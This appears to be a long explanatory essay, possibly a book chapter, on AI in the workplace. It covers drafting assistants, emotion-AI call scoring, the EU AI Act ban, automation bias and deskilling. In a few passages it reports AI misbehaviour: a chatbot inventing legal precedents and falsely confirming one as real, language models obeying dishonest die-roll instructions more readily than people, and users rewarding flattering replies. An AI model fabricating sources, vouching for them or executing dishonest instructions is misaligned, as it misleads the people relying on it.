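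The News International also suggests that smoother drafts might discourage employees from speaking out, but the research it cites doesn't test this, because it measured employees' awareness of AI at work and didn't examine their drafts. A survey of 203 service workers found that those more aware of AI made fewer suggestions and gave fewer safety warnings. A survey of 319 hotel workers found the reverse where managers were supportive. An assistant trained to favor conciliatory messages could plausibly soften a complaint, but it could equally help a nervous employee send one.

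Faster learning is the best supported of the possible benefits, because agents at the software company who had followed many suggestions still worked faster than before when the assistant was down. Better manners are less certain, since the agents there were already close to the top of the scale for positive tone, and at Alibaba the richer wording faded within the chat. For most customers with a payroll problem, quick help in clear English matters more than an agent's individual style. Sameness is a bigger concern in medicine, where six doctors who start from the same draft may all miss the same warning sign.

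Reliance on AI drafts may also affect the assistants themselves. The best agents at the software company followed suggestions more and more often, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats, which developers use to train later versions. If these experts stop writing their own replies, developers will increasingly train the assistant on text it helped to produce, and novices will have fewer new solutions to copy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for signs of this and have found none so far. Agents who started with later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who started with earlier ones.

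## Automated monitoring of workers' emotions

A drafting tool can give Marta sympathetic words, but on the phone she still has to sound as if she means them, and software scores how well she does. Programs that infer people's feelings from their voice, face, writing or body are called emotion recognition, or emotion AI. The technology is new, but American employers were already using interviews to probe workers' unspoken feelings in the 1920s, according to *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023).

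### From a voice to a bonus

The Boston company Cogito sells one of the best-known systems for call centres. According to Cogito's *Real-Time Coaching and Guidance for Your Agents*, the software measures more than 200 acoustic signals while an agent talks and turns them into advice within a few hundred milliseconds. *Emotional Intelligence* lists tone, pitch, talking speed and how often people interrupt among the signals. A model trained on past calls estimates how the conversation is going, and a message appears on the agent's screen.

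In 2019, about 1,700 agents at Humana Pharmacy were starting to use the software. Hot Air's *Machines are training human workers to be more compassionate* (2019) lists some of its messages, including a warning that agents were speaking faster than usual and an "empathy cue", which meant that the agent wasn't showing enough empathy.

After the call, Cogito's software combines the prompts from many calls into a coaching plan for each agent. CX Today's *The Algorithm Never Blinks* reports that data from coaching software can also influence variable pay and disciplinary recommendations. Union representatives in British call centres told Pannini and Benassi (2026) that sentiment scores could change the variable part of pay by up to 40% (*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*).

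Some systems analyse words more than voices. Burger King has announced a headset chatbot called Patty that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses OpenAI's technology to grade calls against more than 50 criteria. Other software reads faces through webcams or looks for emotion in workplace chat.

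### Raising the score without helping the customer

A score for empathy can only count things that tend to go with empathy. Suppose Marta's employer uses this invented formula:

Score = 60 + 8 × (sympathetic phrases) − 6 × (interruptions) − 4 × (long silences)

Marta takes calls from two customers whose claims were rejected. In the first call, she interrupts to check dates, goes quiet while she reads the file, finds the company's mistake and reverses the decision. In the second, she doesn't open the file, says four times how frustrating this must be, and suggests appealing in writing.

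| | Marta reads the file | Marta soothes the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic phrases | 1 | 4 |
| Interruptions | 2 | 0 |
| Long silences | 3 | 0 |
| Score | 60 + 8 − 12 − 12 = 44 | 60 + 32 = 92 |
| Customer's problem | Solved | Unsolved |

The call that helped nobody scores more than twice as high, and it was probably shorter. If Marta's monthly bonus is normally £300 and the score can change it by 40%, £120 depends on scores like these.

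The formula may have looked sensible at first because, before anyone scored calls, the agents who said kind things may also have been the more careful ones. Once pay depends on kind phrases, careless agents learn to say them too, and the phrases become a worse guide to good service, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Adding a term for solved problems would help if the company can tell which problems Marta solved.

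The Daily Upside points out that customers may also exaggerate their anger if they think the software will respond with support or a refund.

### How well outward signs reveal feelings

Americans scowl only about a third of the time when they are angry, an expert told The Atlantic in remarks repeated by Tech Brew, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. As an illustration with invented figures, if office workers were angry 5% of the time and scowled 5% of the time when they weren't angry, 1,000 moments of webcam footage would include 50 angry moments, about 17 of them with a scowl, and 950 others, about 48 of them with a scowl. Software that treats every scowl as anger would miss two-thirds of the anger, and about three in four of its alerts would be wrong.

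Real systems combine many signals, which should improve on this, but workplaces pose another difficulty. Most systems sort expressions into a few basic emotions, an approach that draws heavily on Ekman's work, but workers following display rules can hide those expressions. A flight attendant's smile is partly a job requirement, so it is poor evidence that she is happy. Roemmich and colleagues cite a study in which emotion software failed to match workers' own reports of how they felt.

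Accuracy also seems to differ between groups. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Lauren Rhue in which facial software attributed more negative emotions to Black faces, however much the person smiled. The evidence on voices is more anecdotal. Many of the representatives Pannini and Benassi interviewed suspected that the software was sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse colleagues. Managers and developers typically replied that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Workers can't check this claim because the scoring criteria are hidden from them.

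An employer might object that it cares about how Marta sounds, regardless of what she feels. That is a fair defense of a system that counts interruptions, because counting them doesn't require a theory of emotion. It doesn't justify telling a manager that Marta is unhappy in her job, since that is a claim about what she feels.

### Workers under observation

In 2021, Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew their employer used emotion AI on them, and the other nine imagined how they would react to it. A customer service representative said that when the software judged her "not perky enough", she heard a whisper: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" She said the monitoring drained her.

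A teacher described controlling her face and lowering her voice during online lessons, because the software analysed both and she didn't want her employer to know that she disliked an automated lesson plan. This fits Hochschild's concept of surface acting, but the teacher was doing it partly to protect her privacy. Her employer also demanded deep acting, by using the software's inferences about teachers' emotions to tell them how they should feel about their lessons and warning that they might not be rehired.

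A healthcare aide said that her employer criticised a colleague for lacking warmth with patients after the software detected negative emotions. The colleague felt forced to reveal that she was pregnant. The employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left.

These accounts show how the systems can affect people, but a sample of six workers is too small to show how often they do. The researchers also relied solely on the workers' own descriptions of how they had changed their behaviour. No one compared the teacher's lessons before and after the software was introduced, or checked whether she spoke differently outside lessons.

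The survey by Corvite and colleagues is larger but gives even less direct evidence of conduct, because it analysed what 395 American adults wrote about how emotion AI might affect them at work. About 32% saw no benefit for themselves. Others thought it might improve their well-being or reduce bias, but they listed many more risks. Some expected to perform the right emotions for the software, and others expected to resign. These predictions may be wrong, since people often cope with a system they dislike better or worse than they expect. Almost 72% of those who saw no benefit belonged to a marginalised group, but the researchers had deliberately recruited extra people from such groups, so this figure alone doesn't show that members of these groups were more sceptical than others.

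Workers may also ignore the software. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 agents at a Chinese power company's call centre. The assistant flagged customers' emotions, but one agent said it judged by volume and mistook normal speech for a bad attitude. Most agents disregarded the flags and judged customers' emotions themselves, though they valued the assistant's live transcripts. This evidence is again self-reported, because the researchers had no logs of how agents responded to alerts. Agents would have found it harder to ignore a score that affected their pay.

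How workers feel about emotion monitoring seems to depend heavily on how employers use the scores. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance faced constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Their interviews with union representatives from eight call centres suggested that workers felt less negative about the monitoring where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021), which draws on US data from 1,894 people as well as interviews and focus groups, similarly suggests that unions can reduce emotional exhaustion by pressing for monitoring that is fair and helps workers develop. Both studies describe how workers feel, but neither shows that they treat customers better or worse.

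Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* offers a plausible reason for the difference. Workers who received AI feedback as coaching could use the suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest. When employers used the same feedback to evaluate workers, they often lost the context. Marta's manager, for example, would see that she went quiet but not that she was reading the file.

### Ratings from customers

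Customers, rather than software, often score drivers and other platform workers. A star rating records the customer's opinion directly, so nothing has to be inferred from the pitch or volume of the worker's voice. The worker's manner can still affect their earnings.

Suppose an app averages a driver's last 100 ratings, and she has 90 fives and 10 fours, for an average of 4.90. If a rude passenger gives her one star instead of five, the average falls by 0.04. To offset that, four other passengers would have to give her five stars instead of four. If the platform drops drivers whose average falls too low, she has good reason to smile at the rude passenger, and perhaps to tolerate behaviour she would object to in a friend's car.

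Drivers can't earn good ratings with stock phrases as easily as Marta can satisfy the formula for her calls, because passengers notice whether they got where they were going. But ratings also depend on things drivers can't control, such as traffic, and can reflect customers' prejudices. Drivers need data to contest an unfair decision, and some Uber drivers in Europe have used their right of access under data protection law to get it. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, reported in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage in November 2026, concludes that proposed changes to that law would weaken workers' rights.

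### What employers hope to gain

Employers say that automated scoring makes assessment more consistent. Supervisors used to judge agents on a sample of calls, whereas software can score all of them, which reduces random error. If Marta's scores typically vary by 20 points from call to call, an average of 4 calls will typically be off by 20/√4 = 10 points, but an average of 400 calls will be off by only 20/√400 = 1 point. However, scoring more calls doesn't remove bias. If the software takes 5 points off every call because of her accent, her average will still be about 5 points too low after 400 calls, and it will look more trustworthy than the supervisor's.

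Emotion monitoring is also said to improve service. Cogito credits its software with a 28% increase in customer satisfaction and a 63% rise in employee engagement at Humana, according to Best Practice AI's *Humana achieves 28-percent increase in customer satisfaction*. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, so they are weak evidence without a comparison group. The same applies to the suggestion in Cogito's *Agents Stay* that empathy coaching can reduce staff turnover, which it says runs as high as 30–40% a year.

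The case for training has better support. In an experiment reported in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 478 participants received feedback from an AI coach between practice conversations, some of them about problems at work. By the third conversation, they were using more helpful responses, such as acknowledging the other person's feelings, and fewer unhelpful ones, such as unwanted advice. But they improved on the same points the coach had taught, which would also be expected if they were learning to satisfy a score. And feedback after a practice conversation is gentler than a prompt during a call that counts towards a bonus.

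Employers also want to protect staff from abuse. In 2024 the Japanese company SoftBank announced software that makes an angry caller's voice sound calmer to the agent without changing the words. This might make a day of complaints less draining, though agents would still hear the insults. It could also hide the difference between annoyed and desperate customers.

Another approach is to let a bot do the emotional labour. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised field experiments at a debt-collection firm, which compared human collectors with bots that did not disclose that they were bots. The bots displayed the required emotions more accurately. When the instructions suited the case (friendliness for borrowers who were slightly late, negative emotions for repeated late payers), bots outperformed people by 49–94%. When the instructions were unsuitable,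 the bots did worse than people because they followed them anyway, whereas human collectors may have softened or dropped a tone that was obviously wrong.

The paper recommends using bots to reduce burnout among staff, but collecting more money doesn't show that anyone felt less burnt out. In practice, bots may take the pleasant calls and leave staff with the unpleasant ones. Outsource Accelerator reports that human agents now get one difficult case after another, from customers already frustrated because self-service failed. Agents used to recover during the easy calls. Handing hostile customers to bots would protect staff only if the bots could solve the customers' problems.

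### The European ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace" and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). It covers both employers and the companies that sell the software, and applies from recruitment to dismissal. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025) notes that the Act's reasons for the ban include the limited reliability of emotion recognition.

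The ban is narrower than it sounds. Under the Act's definition, emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a person's way of typing, as Lewis Silkin (2025) points out. Software that judges only the wording of Marta's emails or chat messages therefore seems to fall outside it. The ban also doesn't cover customers, Marassi notes, even when they are talking to an employee. The European Commission's guidelines lead to some fine distinctions:

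| System | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its agents' anger by voice | Banned |
| A supermarket uses cameras to track whether staff are happy | Banned |
| An agent trains with emotion recognition, and the data stay away from HR | Allowed |
| A call centre detects customers' anger | Not covered by this ban |

Human Resources Director's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* describes the training exception. This exception roughly matches the evidence from call centres, where workers objected less to feedback they could use as coaching. But an employer could use the exception for customers to get round the restriction, by measuring how angry Marta's customers sound and ranking her on that, without analysing her own voice.

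Amendments to the AI Act in 2026 left the ban on emotion recognition at work in place. Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package that postponed some of the law's other duties (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later in June. From December 2026, the package also bans apps that create fake nude images. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists emotion recognition at work among nine prohibited practices and classes other AI tools for managing workers as high-risk. Pannini and Benassi expect the requirement for human oversight of those high-risk tools to apply from December 2027.

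It is unclear how strictly authorities will enforce the ban. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that each case needs its own assessment. A borderline case might be software that tells Marta she is speaking too fast and calls the message an "empathy cue". Its maker could argue that it measures only speed, but a regulator could answer that the name shows it infers emotion.

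Britain has no law specific to AI, and the United States has no federal equivalent of the ban. Since 1988, however, American law has prohibited most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff.

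## How relying on advice becomes a habit of deference

Software scores Marta's calls, but the program that recommended rejecting a claim officially leaves the decision to her. At the end of her day, she accepted its recommendation without opening the file. Whether that was a mistake depends on how often the program is right, how serious an error would be, and whether she would have spotted one.

Deference is often sensible, as when people trust a calculator without checking its answers. Automation bias is the kind of deference that leads to mistakes. Marta would show it if she turned down a valid claim because the program recommended it, or if she missed a fraud because the program had not flagged it.

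### What an acceptance rate hides

Suppose the program is right about 90 claims in every 100. Marta and her colleague Tom each accept 90 of its recommendations and reverse the other 10. Tom reads the files before deciding, while Marta picks her 10 more or less at random to look conscientious.

| | Marta | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 81 | 88 |
| Right advice, rejected | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 9 | 2 |
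| Wrong advice, rejected | 1 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 96 |

Tom and Marta both accept 90% of recommendations, but Tom makes 14 more correct decisions. Marta would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which would have given her 90 correct decisions. Ordering staff to reject more advice would help only if they knew which advice to reject. If Marta reversed 30 recommendations at random, she would get only 66 claims right on average.

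An observer can tell Marta from Tom only if they know which advice was wrong. In ordinary work, people may not find that out for months, so most researchers put errors in the advice themselves.

### How good advice stops people checking

Say that opening a file costs Marta £10 of her time and always reveals an error if there is one, and that a wrong decision costs £500. If p is the chance that the program is wrong, checking is worthwhile when

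p × £500 > £10

So she should open files if p is above 2% and can reasonably leave them closed if it is below.

Marta has to estimate p from experience. A simple rule puts the chance of something that has not happened in n attempts at 1/(n + 2). This gives about 8% after ten correct recommendations in a row, and just under 2% after 49. At that point she stops opening files, and her evidence justifies this.

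But her run of correct recommendations may be luck. If the program's true error rate is 5%, about 8% of claims handlers will see 49 correct recommendations in a row (0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.08). They will then skip a £10 check that is worth £25 on average. They also stop collecting the evidence that could correct them, because they can't tell a wrong decision from a right one without opening the file. And if the first 49 claims were routine, the run is weak evidence of how the program handles an unusual one.

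Conditioning would push Marta the same way. The reward for opening a file is finding an error, which rarely happens with a reliable program, so checking should fade as pecking did when Skinner disconnected the food tray. Skipping the file also gets her home earlier every time. If Marta has only updated an estimate, she should start checking files again as soon as she hears of a serious error, whereas a habit would take longer to change. The experiments on wrong advice each lasted a single session, which is too short to distinguish the two explanations.

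### Puzzles with a planted error

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a defined task but stay in charge, as when they use a calculator. Their experiments used seven puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

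In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

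Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They also ended up more confident than people working alone (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the advice was wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to come up with on their own, so some participants would have given it anyway. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a fairer measure, though it includes puzzles on which participants didn't ask for help, which makes the effect look smaller. Averaged across good and bad advice, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, slightly more than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

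I would also put less weight on the word "surrender".

It describes a state of mind, but the experiment recorded only answers. A participant could have read the chatbot's explanation, thought it over and found it convincing.

A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They made more mistakes than people with unlimited time, but when they consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often (72% compared with 75%).

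Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback made more difference. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% for the other half. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. Even so, their accuracy was only 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without the chatbot.

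Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so the result doesn't show which one worked. Marta gets neither, and if she wrongly rejects a claim, she may not find out until the customer appeals months later, if at all.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow them.

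### Doctors with a faulty adviser

Puzzles designed to fool people are a poor model of skilled work, and few participants had been trained to spot a chatbot's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

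Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group received faulty advice on only three. If that advice didn't affect their scores on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the cases with faulty advice would be about 23 points.

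About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so the trial measures the effect of having access to a faulty chatbot more than the effect of reading its advice. The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but because it had no group without AI, it does not show that these doctors would have done better with no advice.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy on 72 doctors with similar training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

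The paper's description of this as a way to preserve clinical judgement may be too generous. The ratings came from three other language models, so a doctor who rejected ChatGPT's diagnosis because the light was red may have been deferring to those models instead. The ratings are still useful when the models make different mistakes, but a mistake they all share will get a green light.

### Errors that outlive the adviser

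An AI's advice can continue to influence people after it stops. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes three experiments in which people did a simulated medical classification task with or without help from an AI that made systematic errors. When the AI's suggestions stopped, people who had worked with it kept making the same errors.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports that participants could do the task well without help and that the AI's errors were noticeable. They seem to have treated the AI as a teacher and learned its rule. A warning that the AI might be wrong reduced this effect. The paper also describes a case study in which clinicians' own decisions shifted, apparently unintentionally, after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

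A machine can also learn a slight human bias and amplify it in the people who use it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this in 1,401 people. In one task, participants judged whether a group of faces looked happier or sadder on average. They were slightly biased towards "sad", and an algorithm trained on their answers was much more biased. New participants who worked with the algorithm then became more biased towards "sad", including in the judgements they made before seeing its answer. Their bias grew more than that of people who worked with other people.

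If that carries over to call centres, software that flags customers as angry a little too often could teach Marta to hear anger that isn't there, though nobody has tested this.

### Giving up sooner

An adviser that is always right can still leave people worse off once it is taken away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a chatbot, based on GPT-5, that already had the answer to every problem. Participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After about 10 minutes the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

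| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the damage. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak students with a chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. The second experiment screened people with a test they took before the chatbot was available, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was in the reading experiment.

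Part of the remaining gap is missed practice. People without the chatbot had just worked through 11 fraction problems, seeing the solution whenever they got one wrong. Many chatbot users had copied out answers instead, so they had mostly missed a chance to improve rather than lost a skill. Among people with the chatbot, the 61% who said they had mainly used it for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may just have been more motivated.

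Skipping is harder to explain by lack of practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI "conditions people to expect immediate answers", so that unaided work comes to feel slow. To show conditioning in the stricter sense, they would have needed to vary what happened when people asked, for instance by making the chatbot slow or unhelpful for some of them. They didn't, and annoyance at losing the chatbot without notice would produce the same result. They tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether the effect lasted ten minutes or much longer.

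Professionals who are learning something new show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, reports that those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

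How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The two main groups differed most in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Engineers need this skill to catch an AI's mistakes, so people who defer to AI while learning may later have little choice but to keep doing so.

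Working with AI doesn't always erode skill. When their AI assistant crashed, the support agents who had followed its suggestions still worked faster than they had before they started using it. But they had been handling every conversation themselves and could see whether a suggestion worked.

### Colonoscopy without the green box

Experienced professionals have more skill to lose than beginners, and the best-known evidence that they lose it comes from four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious, but they used it only on some days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at the examinations done without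 it.

In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, on days when it was off, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when the software was on.

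The weakness of this comparison is that the software was not the only thing that changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for other ways in which patients from the waiting list differed. A comparison group of clinics that never got the software would have helped separate its effect from these other changes.

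One of the study's less quoted figures adds to the doubt. With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is still below the 28.4% they had managed before they ever used it. Earlier trials had found that such software raises detection. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation needs no loss of skill. (The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.)

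Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal about this kind of software. The Polish result is weak evidence that doctors' skills decay within three months, but it is a good reason to run a proper trial.

### Citations that nobody looked up

Court filings can show when lawyers have deferred to chatbots, because chatbots sometimes invent legal precedents and lawyers have cited them. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six non-existent decisions. One of the lawyers had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, the source he was supposed to be checking, whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was.

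By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 cases of fabrication worldwide. It covers only those that came to light, and many came from people representing themselves, who had no professional habits to lose. Penalties have grown. In 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. One lawyer had used AI to draft an outline, and colleagues at the other firm based a brief on it without knowing where the citations came from. The official wrote that the false authorities had almost persuaded him. In Alabama the same year, a judge removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines were not deterring anyone.

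These cases show that trained people skip a check that takes minutes and protects their careers. They don't show how common this is, because nobody counts the briefs in which someone checked the citations. They also don't show that AI made the lawyers careless, since some may already have spent years copying citations from colleagues without reading them.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

People can also delegate an act they would be ashamed to do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12–16% chose full honesty. When they had to specify the rule the machine should follow, about three-quarters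 were honest.

So using the machine did not by itself make people dishonest, but the dial let them ask for profit without explicitly asking for a lie. Language models also carried out openly dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did, so Marta's employer may not realize that using them removes a safeguard, the chance that a clerk will refuse. These were short experiments with small stakes, and they don't show that anyone became less honest in later dealings.

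### Handing over personal decisions

Outside work, there is often no right answer to check a chatbot's advice against. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, or in which users left moral judgements or decisions that depend on their own values to Claude. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

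Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

In some of these conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic partner, appeared to send the chatbot's text word for word, and came back for the next message, continuing for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Others asked whether they were in the wrong and accepted the chatbot's verdict. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and regretting it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." The true number may be higher, because people who regret a message may not go back to tell the chatbot.

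Users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe risk than to conversations in general, but fewer to those in which they had already acted and showed regret. Like the higher ratings for flattery, this suggests that approval in the moment is a poor guide to what people will want later.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found the risky patterns becoming more common. They can't tell whether individual users came to defer more, because they didn't track anyone from one conversation to the next. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or the same people may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. They also stress that deference is not harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors.

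### When the machine is the better judge

Much of this evidence comes from studies that used rigged advice. Real systems are right far more than half the time, and on a growning number of tasks they are right more often than professionals. On those tasks, someone who insists on their own judgement will make more mistakes, which may harm other people.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 gained almost nothing from a system that diagnosed better than they did. Models have improved a great deal since then.

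Deferring also makes sense arithmetically when the program is more accurate than the person. Suppose the claims program is right 95% of the time and Marta 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 claims they will disagree about 23 times. Marta will be wrong in 19 of those cases (0.95 × 0.20) and the program in 4 (0.05 × 0.80). She will get 80 claims right if she overrules it whenever they disagree, and 95 if she always defers. To do better than 95, she must correct more of the program's 4 mistakes than she adds by overruling it in the 19 cases where it is right.

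The objection is correct that Marta should usually defer on routine claims, but by deferring she gives up the chance of catching those 4. That chance depends on her making different mistakes from the program, and the work on inherited errors suggests that people who learn from a system come to share its mistakes. The company would then still have a human reviewer, but she would approve the program's errors. This matters little for a £50 claim that the customer can appeal, but a lot when an error is grave or hard to reverse, or when the same fault affects thousands of people before anyone notices.

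Skills matter when the system may be unavailable or unable to handle the task. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which most people can forget without harm now that they have GPS. But a doctor who has to do a colonoscopy when the software is off still needs the skill, and a junior engineer who never learned to debug has no earlier skill to fall back on. A program that is right 95% of the time on average may also do much worse on the unusual cases for which a company most wants a person.

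Some decisions require more than accuracy. A customer whose claim Marta rejects can fairly ask why, and Marta can't explain the decision if she hasn't read the file. If a chatbot writes her apology to her sister, the wording may well be better than her own, but her sister presumably wants to know what Marta thinks.

Employers could encourage staff to keep checking advice by planting errors, as airports do by adding images of weapons to baggage scans. If the claims program gave a few deliberately wrong recommendations each week and told Marta straight away whether she had caught them, she would again have some reason to open the files. Her employer would also learn how much wrong advice she accepts, which it can't tell from her acceptance rate. The puzzle experiments with money and feedback suggest this might work, although participants still followed most of the wrong advice.

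## How long-run change is measured

It takes months or years to see whether Marta's habits last, and the people who use a system most over that time are rarely typical. People who are already lonely seek out chatbots, and people who are already angry seek out arguments, so simply comparing heavy users with everyone else can make a harmless system look harmful.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 have just moved to a new city. On a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, the newcomers average 70 and the others 30. A chatbot that has no effect on loneliness then becomes available. The newcomers have fewer people to talk to, so 60% of them use it every day, compared with 10% of the others.

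| | Newcomers | Others | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 120 | 80 | 54 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 720 | 34 |

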